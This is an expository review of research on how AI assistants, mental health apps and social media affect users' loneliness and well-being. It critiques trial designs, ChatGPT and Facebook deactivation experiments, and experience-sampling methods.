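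If that is right, a manager who measured only cooperation would see an improvement and miss the increases in insomnia and drinking that family members saw. The study got its information on helping from colleagues and its information on sleep and alcohol from family members. This is a strength, because an engineer who answered every question negatively out of gloom could not have produced the whole pattern.

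The survey can't show that AI caused any of it, since engineers with heavy workloads may both use more AI and sleep badly. In a second study, half of 126 property consultants in Indonesia were told to avoid AI for three days while the other half used it as much as possible. The results were similar to the survey's, except that AI use wasn't linked to drinking. But three days is very short, and being told to give up a familiar tool or use it constantly is unusual enough to affect people's mood. The paper also appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release, so most participants probably used older kinds of AI that couldn't hold much of a conversation. It provides an early reason to ask workers about sleep and loneliness, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect of a current writing or coding assistant would be.

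Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the tool is taken away. In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*, 3,562 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing an email or a performance review, in four online experiments. The target metric, the quality of the work, was higher with AI. When some participants then did a different task without AI, the higher quality didn't carry over. On average, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, but they felt more in control.

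This finding is relevant to whether a homework app could affect the rest of a user's life through competence and motivation. It is also compatible with the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which students with AI enjoyed learning more, because the same tool could make the current task more pleasant and the next one duller by comparison. But Wu and colleagues measured boredom only minutes later, in people doing one-off tasks for strangers, and it may pass within hours. It would take a much longer experiment to establish whether the effect builds up over months of switching between assisted and unassisted work.

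The studies of tutors and coding tools described earlier measured outcomes even closer to the task, namely enjoyment of the learning and course ratings, and didn't measure loneliness, sleep or life satisfaction. An institution can't assume that the effects found in the scribe trials will carry over to these tools. Of the 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, 55 had been typing their notes, a chore they did alone, whereas a tutor or coding tool may replace a question to a classmate or colleague.

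### Self-help apps and contact with people

For an app designed to make people feel better, the target metric is whether they do. Spillovers are changes in other parts of the user's life, such as how often she sees friends, whether she goes to a therapist or how she gets on at work. An app could replace talks with friends, or it could give an anxious student the confidence to go to a party.

Three randomised trials have tested mental health apps. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish with students at three US colleges. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests exercises. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no treatment. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas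 and Vazquez, 2026) studied the effects of giving Mexican women in psychological distress access to Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

| Product | Trial | Main gain compared with no app | Outcomes involving other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 486 students, 6 weeks | Positive mood, 0.33 SD | Loneliness, belonging and closeness to the university |
| ChatMind | 147 adults, 3 weeks | Fewer symptoms of depression, 0.47 SD | None |
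| ChatGPT | Same trial as ChatMind | Fewer symptoms of depression, 0.44 SD | None |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women, 6 months | Mental health, 0.29 SD | Loneliness, psychotherapy, outings and helping others |

Students given the Flourish app could use it as they liked, although the researchers asked them to aim for at least two days a week. The control group had to wait for access. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster with the app, by an extra 0.05 of a point every two weeks. Belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing also changed more favourably with the app. Negative mood, depression, anxiety and stress didn't differ significantly between the groups.

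The benefits are less certain than the significant results suggest. The p-values for the difference in trends ranged from 0.020 for positive mood to 0.047 for resilience. With eight main outcomes, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a value below about 0.006, which none of them meets. However, the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, almost all the outcomes moved in the hoped-for direction, and dropout was nearly the same in both groups. A small benefit seems likely, but the students knew whether they had the app, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that feeling supported could explain some of the result.

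The amount of use is also uncertain. The paper reports an average of 3.49 days a week, but its figures for the three two-week periods add up to about 16 days over six weeks, or 2.6 a week. All of these figures are based on numbers that students copied from the app's activity log. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, who also led the 15-minute companion experiments, advises the company and holds shares in it. The researchers who collected the data at the three colleges declared no conflicts.

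Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because the app encourages students to do things with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. If so, Flourish would work in the opposite way to the homework app, by sending users back to their friends. But the researchers' list of measures doesn't include how many people students saw or how long they spent with them. The loneliness score can't distinguish a student who feels less lonely because she has joined a choir from one who feels less lonely because a friendly chatbot asks about her day. A larger trial, planned for 2,500 students, could help to separate these explanations. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Study of Student Flourishing*, it will test whether the app works better when combined with a human buddy.

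**ChatMind and ChatGPT.** Kuta and colleagues recruited 185 adults and analysed data from 147. For three weeks, one group had three sessions a week with ChatMind, which helps users define a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another group talked to ChatGPT equally often about whatever was bothering them. A third group did neither.

Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians usually regard as a noticeable improvement. General well-being on the WHO-5 didn't change significantly with either chatbot, but the trial was too small to show that they relieved symptoms without improving well-being. ChatMind's estimated effect on well-being was a gain of 0.12 SD, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.51, so the gain could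 have been about as large as the improvement in depression.

The special-purpose chatbot had no detectable advantage over ChatGPT on any measure, though the margin of error on that comparison was about 0.4 SD in either direction. This is the most commercially important comparison for the company that sells the chatbot. The result is also mildly reassuring about applying findings on general-purpose assistants to narrow products, at least when people use both to discuss their problems.

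The paper's follow-up figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the number of people who completed the final survey as 28, 36 and 28 in the three groups, or 92 in total. A table shows that only 71 didn't drop out, with losses of 66% in the ChatMind group and 44% in the untreated group. The researchers' concern about higher dropout with ChatMind matches the table and contradicts the text. If the table is right, the people who disliked ChatMind may be largely missing from its results.

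Kuta and colleagues had a comparison group and measured depression, anxiety and well-being, but not loneliness or contact with other people. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults using a chatbot built for mental health and measured social connection as well. That pilot had no comparison group, and its first two authors work for the company Slingshot AI.

**Mindsurf.** Angelucci and colleagues gave half of 1,964 women free access to the app and had the others wait six months. They planned from the start to look for spillovers, so besides depression, anxiety and stress, they measured sleep, missed work, social media use, loneliness and visits to a psychotherapist. They particularly wanted to know whether a cheap app would keep people from getting better care.

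The app improved mental health by 0.29 SD and improved sleep. An index of employment, hours and absence from work improved by 0.10 SD. The likelihood of having seen a psychotherapist in the past month rose by 35%, mainly among the women who were most distressed at the start, so the app added to this kind of human contact instead of replacing it. The researchers suggest that milder symptoms may make it easier to seek help. The extra therapy explains less than half of the improvement in mental health.

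Seeing a therapist is different from seeing a friend. The women also reported how many days in the past week they had gone out for leisure or helped someone with homework. These answers went into a wider index of healthful behaviour, which improved. Because the index also covers exercise, self-care and shouting in anger, it could have improved without the women spending any more time with people. The introduction, which sets out the main findings, doesn't mention the effect on loneliness.

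The trial suggests that retention can be a misleading measure of an app's benefits. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used Mindsurf. After two months 36% were active, and after six months fewer than 10% were. Average use over the whole period was about four hours, yet the benefits persisted. In a second random draw, the researchers gave some women six months of access and others three. The longer access increased use by 39% but brought no additional benefit.

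Angelucci and colleagues think many women learned something useful early on, such as a breathing exercise or a better bedtime routine, and no longer needed the app. They did find that women with access practised such techniques more often. If they are right, these women stopped using the app because it had helped them.

In a trial of 995 distressed students, one group used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks, another attended face-to-face group therapy and a third waited, according to ReachMD. Group therapy is a tougher comparison than a waiting list. The researchers measured life satisfaction and general well-being as well as symptoms. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the AI program eased symptoms and improved well-being. Group therapy also brings students together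 every week, which gives them a chance to make friends that a chatbot doesn't offer, even if it relieves symptoms equally well.

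## Experiments in which people stop using a product

The trials of Flourish and Mindsurf compared people who had just received an app with people still waiting for it. This design stops working once nearly everyone has the product. If almost every pupil in a school has used the homework app for two years, the few who never took it up are unusual, and giving it to them would show only how it affects latecomers. Researchers can instead run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay a random half of the users to stop for a month and compare them with the other half.

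Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that AI research will need this method more as fewer people remain who don't use AI. Their experiment with 625 ChatGPT users is more directly relevant than any trial described so far to the question of whether a tool for ordinary tasks can make people lonelier.

### How the method works

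Economists developed much of the procedure by studying Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues describe each step of an experiment they ran around the 2018 US midterm elections.

"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" recruited people through Facebook advertisements for a study of internet browsing. The advertisements didn't mention social media or quitting, since that might have attracted mainly people who already wanted to stop. People who used Facebook for 15 minutes a day or less were ineligible, because stopping would hardly change their lives.

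Next, the researchers asked each participant for the smallest payment she would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. People tend to bargain when asked this, so the researchers used a procedure that made it in her interest to answer honestly. A computer had already drawn an offer. If the offer was higher than her answer, she received the full offer and had to stay off Facebook. If it was lower, she kept Facebook and received nothing. Suppose her true minimum was $80. Answering $150 couldn't raise the offer, and she would miss a payment she wanted if the computer had drawn $102. Answering $20 could commit her to staying off Facebook for only $30.

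The draw also assigned participants to groups at random. About 35% were offered $102, almost everyone else was offered $0, and a handful were offered a random amount. The researchers then compared only people whose minimum price for quitting was below $102, so chance alone decided which of them stopped using Facebook. The results apply to the roughly three in five users who would quit at that price, and are weak evidence about the others, who valued Facebook more.

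To check that people had stopped, the researchers ran a program that tried to load their public profile pages about four times a day. A page loads only if the account is active. Anyone who had reactivated their account got an automatic email. The researchers surveyed both groups before and after the four weeks and sent them a daily text message asking about happiness, emotions or loneliness. A few weeks later, they asked both groups how much they were using Facebook.

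The control group also had to deactivate, but only for 24 hours. Although this slightly shrinks the difference between the groups, it is meant to make them alike in other ways. People who refuse to deactivate at all drop out before the randomisation, and everyone who remains knows that the study involves quitting. Later experiments kept this feature.

### Facebook and Instagram

In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. An index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, loneliness, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Responses to daily text messages also showed an improvement, but it wasn't statistically significant. Several weeks after the experiment, people who had stopped were still using the Facebook app about 23% less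 than the control group.

Users had nevertheless wanted a median of $100 and an average of $180 to give up Facebook for the four weeks. After a month without it, they wanted about 13% less to stay off for another month. Allcott told the American Economic Association that participants missed Facebook and still valued it more than other popular apps. The journal version, "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the usual methods may overstate the value of a free product. But users still placed most of the original value on Facebook after the month away, so misjudgement probably explains only part of the gap between how much they valued it and how they felt without it. They also knew less about the news without Facebook, and someone may reasonably want to be informed even if it makes her slightly less happy. A product can therefore be worth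 a lot to its users and still have a harmful well-being spillover.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger repeat of the experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published the study in 2026. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of users $150 to stop using the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stop for one week.

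Stopping Facebook use improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and stopping Instagram use improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested, most of them political. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the median user to just above the 52nd percentile.

Seven earlier experiments in which people left social media for at least a week had found improvements of 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11. The largest estimate came from a study of 140 people. The biggest experiments found effects only about half that average, which is a reason to expect the first estimates for AI to shrink too.

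The researchers also tracked some participants' phone use. About three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all the time saved by leaving Instagram. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and provides little evidence about what happens when people spend less time on their phones.

### Meta's unpublished study

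Meta had also tried the method itself. Court filings in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other platforms describe a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, that the company ran with the survey firm Nielsen. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and decided internally that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the findings. At least one employee disagreed, insisting in an internal message quoted by Firstpost that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

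Meta disputes the school districts' account. Fast Company reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was disappointing because it failed to overcome "expectation effects", which occur when people's beliefs about a product influence what they report. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after quitting because she expects to.

This is a fair objection to any deactivation experiment, because participants know they have lost Facebook. It is a reason to improve the design, as the large experiments of the same year, in which Meta took part, did by giving the control group a week off. Even then, Allcott and his co-authors said they couldn't rule out the problem completely. The press reports on Project Mercury give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so it adds little to the published estimates.

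### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to AI in May, June and July 2026. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States and invited the 1,250 who qualified. To qualify, people had to have ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have had it for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of the 625 participants to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day.

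The participants used AI much as they might use a set of single-purpose tools. Most of them (84.4%) used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. About a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of tutors and writing tools than trials of companion chatbots are.

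An extension in each participant's browser blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also read the list of recent conversations in the person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations held on a phone or another computer. Participants answered one survey before the break, four during it and a sixth two weeks after it ended, plus eleven short daily surveys. A research grant from OpenAI funded the participants' payments. According to the paper, the team had decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money, and OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

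The table shows how the group that stopped for 14 days changed relative to the group that stopped for one.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
| People interacted with, daily reports | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
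| Time spent socialising, daily reports | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, daily reports | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |

The loneliness result is about as large as the effect in the opening example, in which six people in ten change one answer on the questionnaire by one step. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be about twice the estimate or almost zero. The later figure of −0.16 has a wider interval, from about −0.30 to −0.03. The two intervals overlap too much to conclude that the benefit grew after people got AI back.

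Stopping had no significant effect on emotional state or on a broader measure of well-being. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effects may be concentrated in people's social lives. This is plausible, because emotional and social health were only weakly related in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. But the experiment by Zhao and colleagues was small. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.08 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.22. The 0.06 SD benefit of leaving Facebook is well inside that range, so AI could affect mood as much as Facebook does without this study detecting it.

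Time spent working didn't change significantly either. The researchers take this as a sign that people didn't socialise at the expense of work. But they asked about hours, and someone who loses her writing assistant could work the same eight hours and finish fewer reports.

### Where the extra contact came from

In the daily surveys, the difference between the groups in the number of people they interacted with grew by 0.014 SD a day, and the difference in time spent socialising grew by 0.024 SD a day. If the difference in socialising time grew in a straight line, it went from about zero at the start of the fortnight to almost 0.3 SD at the end. This growth was significant, which is why the paper's abstract can describe an increase in socialising over the period as significant. The average increase wasn't significant, but it included early days on which little had changed.

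The effect may have grown slowly because people have to rebuild a habit. A woman who has been asking ChatGPT what to cook might not ring her mother for a recipe on the first evening, but she might by the second week. If so, a one-week trial would understate the effect. Alternatively, the effect may only appear to grow because the control group lost more of its members, which could have made the groups less comparable.

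Participants' own accounts partly support displacement. At the end, the researchers asked people in the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed and used a language model to sort the answers. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or worse social life. In 19% of answers, people said they had sought out more contact. In 8%, they mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working out ideas with colleagues.

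This second group, about 20 people, is the most relevant to the homework app. If they alone produced the whole fall in loneliness, each would have needed to improve by about 1.3 SD, which is implausibly large. Some people may have asked for more help without mentioning it. Others said they spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversation, so lost requests for help are probably only part of the explanation.

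In a mediation analysis, Zhao and colleagues used participants' answers about their social lives after one week to predict loneliness at the end of the study. The estimated effect through time spent socialising was −0.025 SD (95% interval −0.057 to −0.001), about a quarter of the main effect. The estimated effect through satisfaction with social interactions was −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010), about half of the main effect. The two estimates come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added together.

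The researchers measured socialising a week earlier, so loneliness at the end of the study can't have caused it. But they didn't randomise how much people socialised, so their analysis, which they call exploratory, has the same weakness as those in the sycophancy and Replika trials. The larger figure is also harder to interpret, because being dissatisfied with one's social interactions is close to what a loneliness questionnaire measures.

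### Years of use and minutes a day

The effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people said they spent on AI before the study (an interaction of 0.002 SD, p = 0.965), although one might expect the heaviest daily users to gain most if AI displaces contact with people. The effect did depend on how long people had had a ChatGPT account (−0.109 SD, p = 0.021). If that figure is per SD of account age, stopping would make someone one SD above the average about 0.2 SD less lonely and hardly change the loneliness of someone one SD below it.

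Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. A pupil who has asked an app for help since she was twelve may never have got used to asking classmates, even if she uses it for only ten minutes a day. A one-month trial with new users could then miss most of the app's effect.

But nobody randomised the age of people's accounts, and those who signed up when ChatGPT was new may differ from later users in their jobs, interests or friends. The lack of a relationship with daily use is also weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in the study was already a regular user and people are poor judges of how long they spend on things. In the 2020 experiments, which used Meta's own records, heavier users of Facebook and Instagram didn't benefit significantly more from stopping either.

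### How firm the loneliness result is

Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one of 0.1. Repeated surveys and adjustment for starting scores made the study more sensitive than planned, but it still had only about a 60% chance of producing a significant result if the true effect is 0.1 SD. Significant estimates from studies with limited sensitivity also tend to be too large. In this study, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least about 1.8 times the true effect.

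A more specific worry is that 26% of the control group had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. This is probably because the 14-day group received an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the control group received $5.71. The one-day break for controls was meant to limit this kind of imbalance. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the gap in dropout was only about two percentage points.

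Of every 100 people told to stop for two weeks, 86 finished the study, compared with 74 of every 100 controls. So about 12 of those 86 would probably have dropped out if they had been controls. For dropout to explain the whole effect on loneliness, these 12 would need to have improved by about 0.7 SD more than the other 74. If loneliness is as stable as it was in the trial by Fang and colleagues, they would have to be close to the 12 most improved people in the whole group. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could easily explain part of an effect this small.

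The researchers adjust for dropout statistically. Their main analysis uses the surveys people completed before leaving, and a second gives more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left. Both methods assume that, among people with similar recorded characteristics, dropping out is unrelated to changes in loneliness. They would not correct for a control participant leaving because she had made new friends and lost interest in the surveys.

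The analysis also departed from the registered plan, which was to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for loneliness at the start. The main results instead come from a model that uses all the surveys and estimates the average change over the period. Zhao and colleagues disclose this and report that the planned kind of comparison, with the extra weighting for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. They also got consistent results without the demographic adjustments, which they hadn't planned either.

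An effect of similar size might still not be significant, however. The follow-up survey used the planned kind of comparison, and its margin of error was about 50% wider than the main model's. If the comparison at the end of the break was about equally precise per person, an effect of 0.10 SD would have a p-value of about 0.12. The main model is more sensitive partly because it treats each survey as new evidence. If a participant has a lonely fortnight for an unrelated reason, all four of her later answers will reflect it, and a model that allows only for stable differences between people can then give too narrow a margin of error. Using all the data is sensible, but the result looks less secure than its p-value of 0.028 suggests.

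Participants also knew which group they were in, as in Meta's internal study. Someone paid $80 to give up AI for two weeks, who also answers daily questions about how many people she has seen, can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. The questions may also prompt her to see more people.

The null results are weak evidence that participants weren't just saying the break did them good. If they had been, we would expect better moods as well as less loneliness, but emotional state didn't change significantly. This argument would fail if participants had guessed that the study was specifically about social life. A stronger check would be to record something other than people's answers, such as the number of calls they make or how often they eat with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues had such a record for AI use, and it showed a weaker effect than people's answers did. Two weeks after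 the break, people in the 14-day group said they were using AI considerably less than the control group (−0.43 SD for time), but the ChatGPT data that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

At the same follow-up, they felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The researchers suggest that these effects take time to develop. People may also have felt proud of managing without AI. The timing is odd for an effect of being without AI, because they had been free to use it again for two weeks.

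People who agree to be paid to stop using a product also differ from other users. A programmer whose job depends on AI wouldn't give it up for $40 a week, and a housebound woman who relies on it for most of her questions might not either. The study doesn't measure how stopping would affect them.

### The effect on people who really stopped

All the figures above compare the groups as assigned, but some people told to stop for two weeks didn't. Among those in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% fully complied. Dividing the main effect by this share gives a rough complier effect:

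−0.099 / 0.81 ≈ −0.12 SD

This assumes that being told to stop affected only the people who stopped, and that people who broke the rules got no benefit. The second assumption is too strict, because Zhao and colleagues counted a person as non-compliant after a single message, and someone who sent one message on day nine still had almost two weeks without AI. If partial breaks helped nearly as much as full ones, the effect on people who complied was closer to −0.10 SD.

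Other errors would push the estimate the opposite way. The 81% covers only people who finished the study. If everyone who dropped out of the 14-day group had also gone back to AI, the share would be 70% and the effect about −0.14 SD. The extension could detect ChatGPT use on any device but not the use of a rival assistant on a phone, so some people may have broken the rules without admitting it. The calculation would also credit the break from AI with any effect the extra $74 had on people's social lives.

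The Facebook and Instagram experiments handled partial compliance better because Meta's records showed how many days each person used the platform. The researchers scored everyone on

D = 1 − U / Ū

where U is the share of days the person used the platform and Ū is the average share in the control group. A person who never logged in scores 1, and one who used Facebook as often as the average control scores 0. If controls logged in on 90% of days, someone who did so on 9% would score 0.9 and count as having almost stopped. A company that makes a tutor or a note-taking tool has the same kind of records and could do this easily.

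### From every assistant to one product

Zhao and colleagues blocked all the common assistants to estimate how AI help as a whole affects regular users. Taking away a single homework app at a school would have a different effect, because pupils could turn to something else. Most would probably ask ChatGPT the same questions, much as people who left Instagram moved to other apps. They would message their classmates no more than before, so the experiment would show that the homework app has no effect on loneliness. That result would help a school decide whether to cancel its subscription, but it would mislead a school wondering whether AI homework help in general has isolated its pupils.

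An experiment with three groups could answer both questions. One group would keep everything, another would lose the homework app, and the third would lose all AI assistants. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the product, and the difference between the first and third would be the effect of AI help. But the effect of one product is likely to be small. Even if starting and final scores correlated at 0.88, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 1,420 pupils per group.

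The overall effect can't be broken down by use either, because ChatGPT users write emails, look up facts, compare products and ask for advice, and the study doesn't show which of these had been keeping them from other people. Asking for help with a bug might replace a conversation with a colleague, while asking how to word an email might not replace any contact. The result therefore applies best to products that answer questions people used to ask each other, such as tutors, coding assistants and advice apps. It applies poorly to an AI scribe, which mostly replaces typing. A companion chatbot would affect a different kind of contact, and these participants seldom used AI for company.

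Participants also stopped alone while the people around them kept using the product, so the experiment can't detect a collective trap like those on TikTok and Instagram. A school could test for one by blocking the homework app for whole classes at once.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

The result does not imply that starting to use AI makes people 0.10 SD lonelier unless people who stop return to the lives they would have had without the product. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

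Some factors would make a deactivation experiment understate the harm. Friendships that lapsed over two years won't all revive in two weeks, and a pupil who never learned to ask classmates for help won't find it easy right away. Losing a familiar tool is also annoying, which makes life without the product look worse in the data than it would be for someone who never had it.

Other effects of a temporary break would make the experiment overstate the harm. People may enjoy the novelty of the break and make plans that they wouldn't keep up for a year. They can also postpone tasks that are harder without AI. A participant who dreads writing a report without it can wait until the two-week break ends and spend the evening with friends, but someone who gave up AI permanently would have to write the report eventually.

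Facebook is a rare case in which researchers have measured the effects of both a product's arrival and people stopping using it. Allcott and his co-authors cite a study that used Facebook's gradual spread through US colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Stopping in 2020 improved adult users' emotional state by 0.060 SD. Both results suggest harm, and the effects are similar in size, which is some reassurance that stopping can reveal at least the direction of a product's effect. But the early Facebook had no news feed, its users were all students, and the two studies measured different outcomes, so the similarity in size may be partly luck.

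The lasting effect of a break from AI suggests that stopping does more than reverse the effects of starting. Participants were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again, even though ChatGPT's records show they weren't using it significantly less than the control group. If both findings are right, people may have learned something during the break that they wouldn't have learned if they had never had the product, such as that a relative is happy to answer tax questions. A school about to introduce a homework app could measure the effects of starting and stopping separately by giving the app to a random half of classes in the first year and later blocking it for a month in a random half of those.

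## Experience sampling: asking people repeatedly in daily life

Most of the trials so far measured loneliness only twice, at the start and end of a few weeks. For a pupil who uses a homework app, those two scores can't show whether she felt lonely just after closing it or at lunch, when she hadn't used it. In experience sampling, people answer short questionnaires on their phones, daily or several times a day, about what they are doing and how they feel. Clinical researchers often call this ecological momentary assessment. Psychologists have used it to study social media for over a decade, but have only recently begun using it to study AI.

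### How a study runs

In *Momentary solitude and affective experiences*, an app sent people a prompt at a random time in each of five two-hour blocks a day, for seven days. It sent reminders after 10 and 20 minutes to those who hadn't answered. Random timing stops people from preparing for the question and covers hours a researcher might not have thought to ask about.

Fixed times are easier to fit around lessons. The young adolescents in *Emotional pathways to aggression* answered five times a day over four school days, at natural breaks such as the end of recess. Each time they described what they had been doing about 20 minutes earlier, so the answers weren't all about the break.

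A study of the homework app could ask pupils what they are doing, who is with them, how good they feel, how lonely they feel, and whom they have asked for help since the last prompt. The company's logs record time spent in the app more accurately than pupils remember it, so the study needn't ask about that. Researchers can match each answer to the minutes of use logged in the previous hour. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* describes a study that similarly linked loneliness ratings to phone data, including call length and time spent in messaging apps.

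The usual alternative is to ask people at the end of the month how lonely they have been. This costs little to run, but a pupil who had a miserable weekend may let it affect her answer for the whole month, and she is unlikely to remember how she felt after using the app on the 9th. The day reconstruction method falls between this and experience sampling. People divide yesterday into episodes, such as the bus ride, lunch and maths homework, and record what they did in each, who was there and how they felt. Arthur Stone, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used it in 2006 to trace emotions through a working day. It doesn't interrupt people and it covers hours when a pupil can't use her phone, but it takes longer to fill in and still relies on memories of the day before.

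### Differences between people and changes within a person

Repeated answers let researchers separate two questions that a single survey mixes up. They can ask whether people who use a product more are lonelier than other people, and whether a given person is lonelier than usual after using it. A multilevel model estimates both at once:

loneliness*ᵢₜ* = *a* + *B* × *x̄ᵢ* + (*W* + *wᵢ*) × (*xᵢₜ* − *x̄ᵢ*) + *uᵢ* + *eᵢₜ*

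Here *xᵢₜ* is 1 if person *i* used the app in the hour before prompt *t* and 0 if she didn't, and *x̄ᵢ* is the share of her prompts that followed use. *B* compares people with each other, *W* is the average change within a person, and *wᵢ* allows that change to differ between people. *uᵢ* covers whatever else makes her lonelier than other people in general, *eᵢₜ* covers whatever else makes her lonelier at that moment, and *a* is a constant.

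Suppose three pupils each answer 100 prompts, rating their loneliness from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented.

| Pupil | Prompts that followed use | Loneliness without recent use | Loneliness after use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 20 | 18 | 19.8 |
| Beth | 30% | 30 | 28 | 29.4 |
| Cara | 50% | 40 | 38 | 39.0 |

Each pupil is 2 points less lonely in the hour after using the app, so *W* is −2. But pupils' average loneliness is 4.8 points higher for every extra 10% of their prompts that follow use, so *B* is +48. An analyst who pooled all 300 answers and ignored who gave them would find loneliness 4.3 points higher after use, because Cara gave more than half of the answers that followed use.

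Neither *B* nor *W* measures the effect of having the app. Cara may use the app so much because she was already lonely, or she may have become lonely over two years of using it, and *B* would be the same either way. *W* compares each pupil with herself, so her family and personality can't explain it, but anything that changes from hour to hour still can. If pupils use the app mainly after dinner, when their parents are home, the company at dinner may account for the 2 points.

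### Facebook and later mood

In *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013) sent 82 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, five text messages a day for two weeks. Participants rated their mood, worry and loneliness on 100-point scales, along with how much they had used Facebook and had direct contact with others since the last message. They answered 83.6% of the messages on average.

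The data contain a real reversal like the one in the table. People who used Facebook more than others had more direct contact (a correlation of 0.26). But in periods when a given person used Facebook more than usual, she had less direct contact than usual (−0.24). An ordinary survey would have found only the first pattern, and researchers might have taken it as evidence against displacement.

The more a participant used Facebook between two messages, the worse they felt at the second, after adjusting for their mood at the first. Use one SD higher was associated with a mood about 2.4 points worse, or 0.09 SD. Participants who used Facebook more over the two weeks also had a less favourable change in life satisfaction. Kross and colleagues call this a decline, but the sample's average satisfaction rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.13 on a 7-point scale, so some heavy users' satisfaction may have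 risen, but by less than that of lighter users.

People used Facebook more after feeling lonely, but not after feeling bad. Adjusting for loneliness didn't change the link between Facebook use and mood, but adjusting for direct contact reduced it by over a third. Some of the apparent harm may therefore have come from being alone, which is when people tend to open Facebook. The researchers wrote that only experiments could establish the cause.

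Later observational work didn't settle the question. *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life* describes the findings on Facebook and life satisfaction as complex and often conflicting. In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, average daily use among people aged 13 to 34 rose from 4% to 70% between 2008 and 2019, without a correspondingly large and uniform change in well-being. But we can infer little about anyone's mood on a particular afternoon from national averages. The deactivation experiments are a better check on the 2013 result. They found an effect in the same direction, but leaving Facebook improved emotional state by only 0.06 SD.

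### Effects that differ from one adolescent to the next

Repeated answers can also reveal opposite effects that cancel out in an average. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, prompted 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week and collected 2,155 answers, with 83.2% compliance. On average, the adolescents were neither more nor less happy when they had recently used social media.

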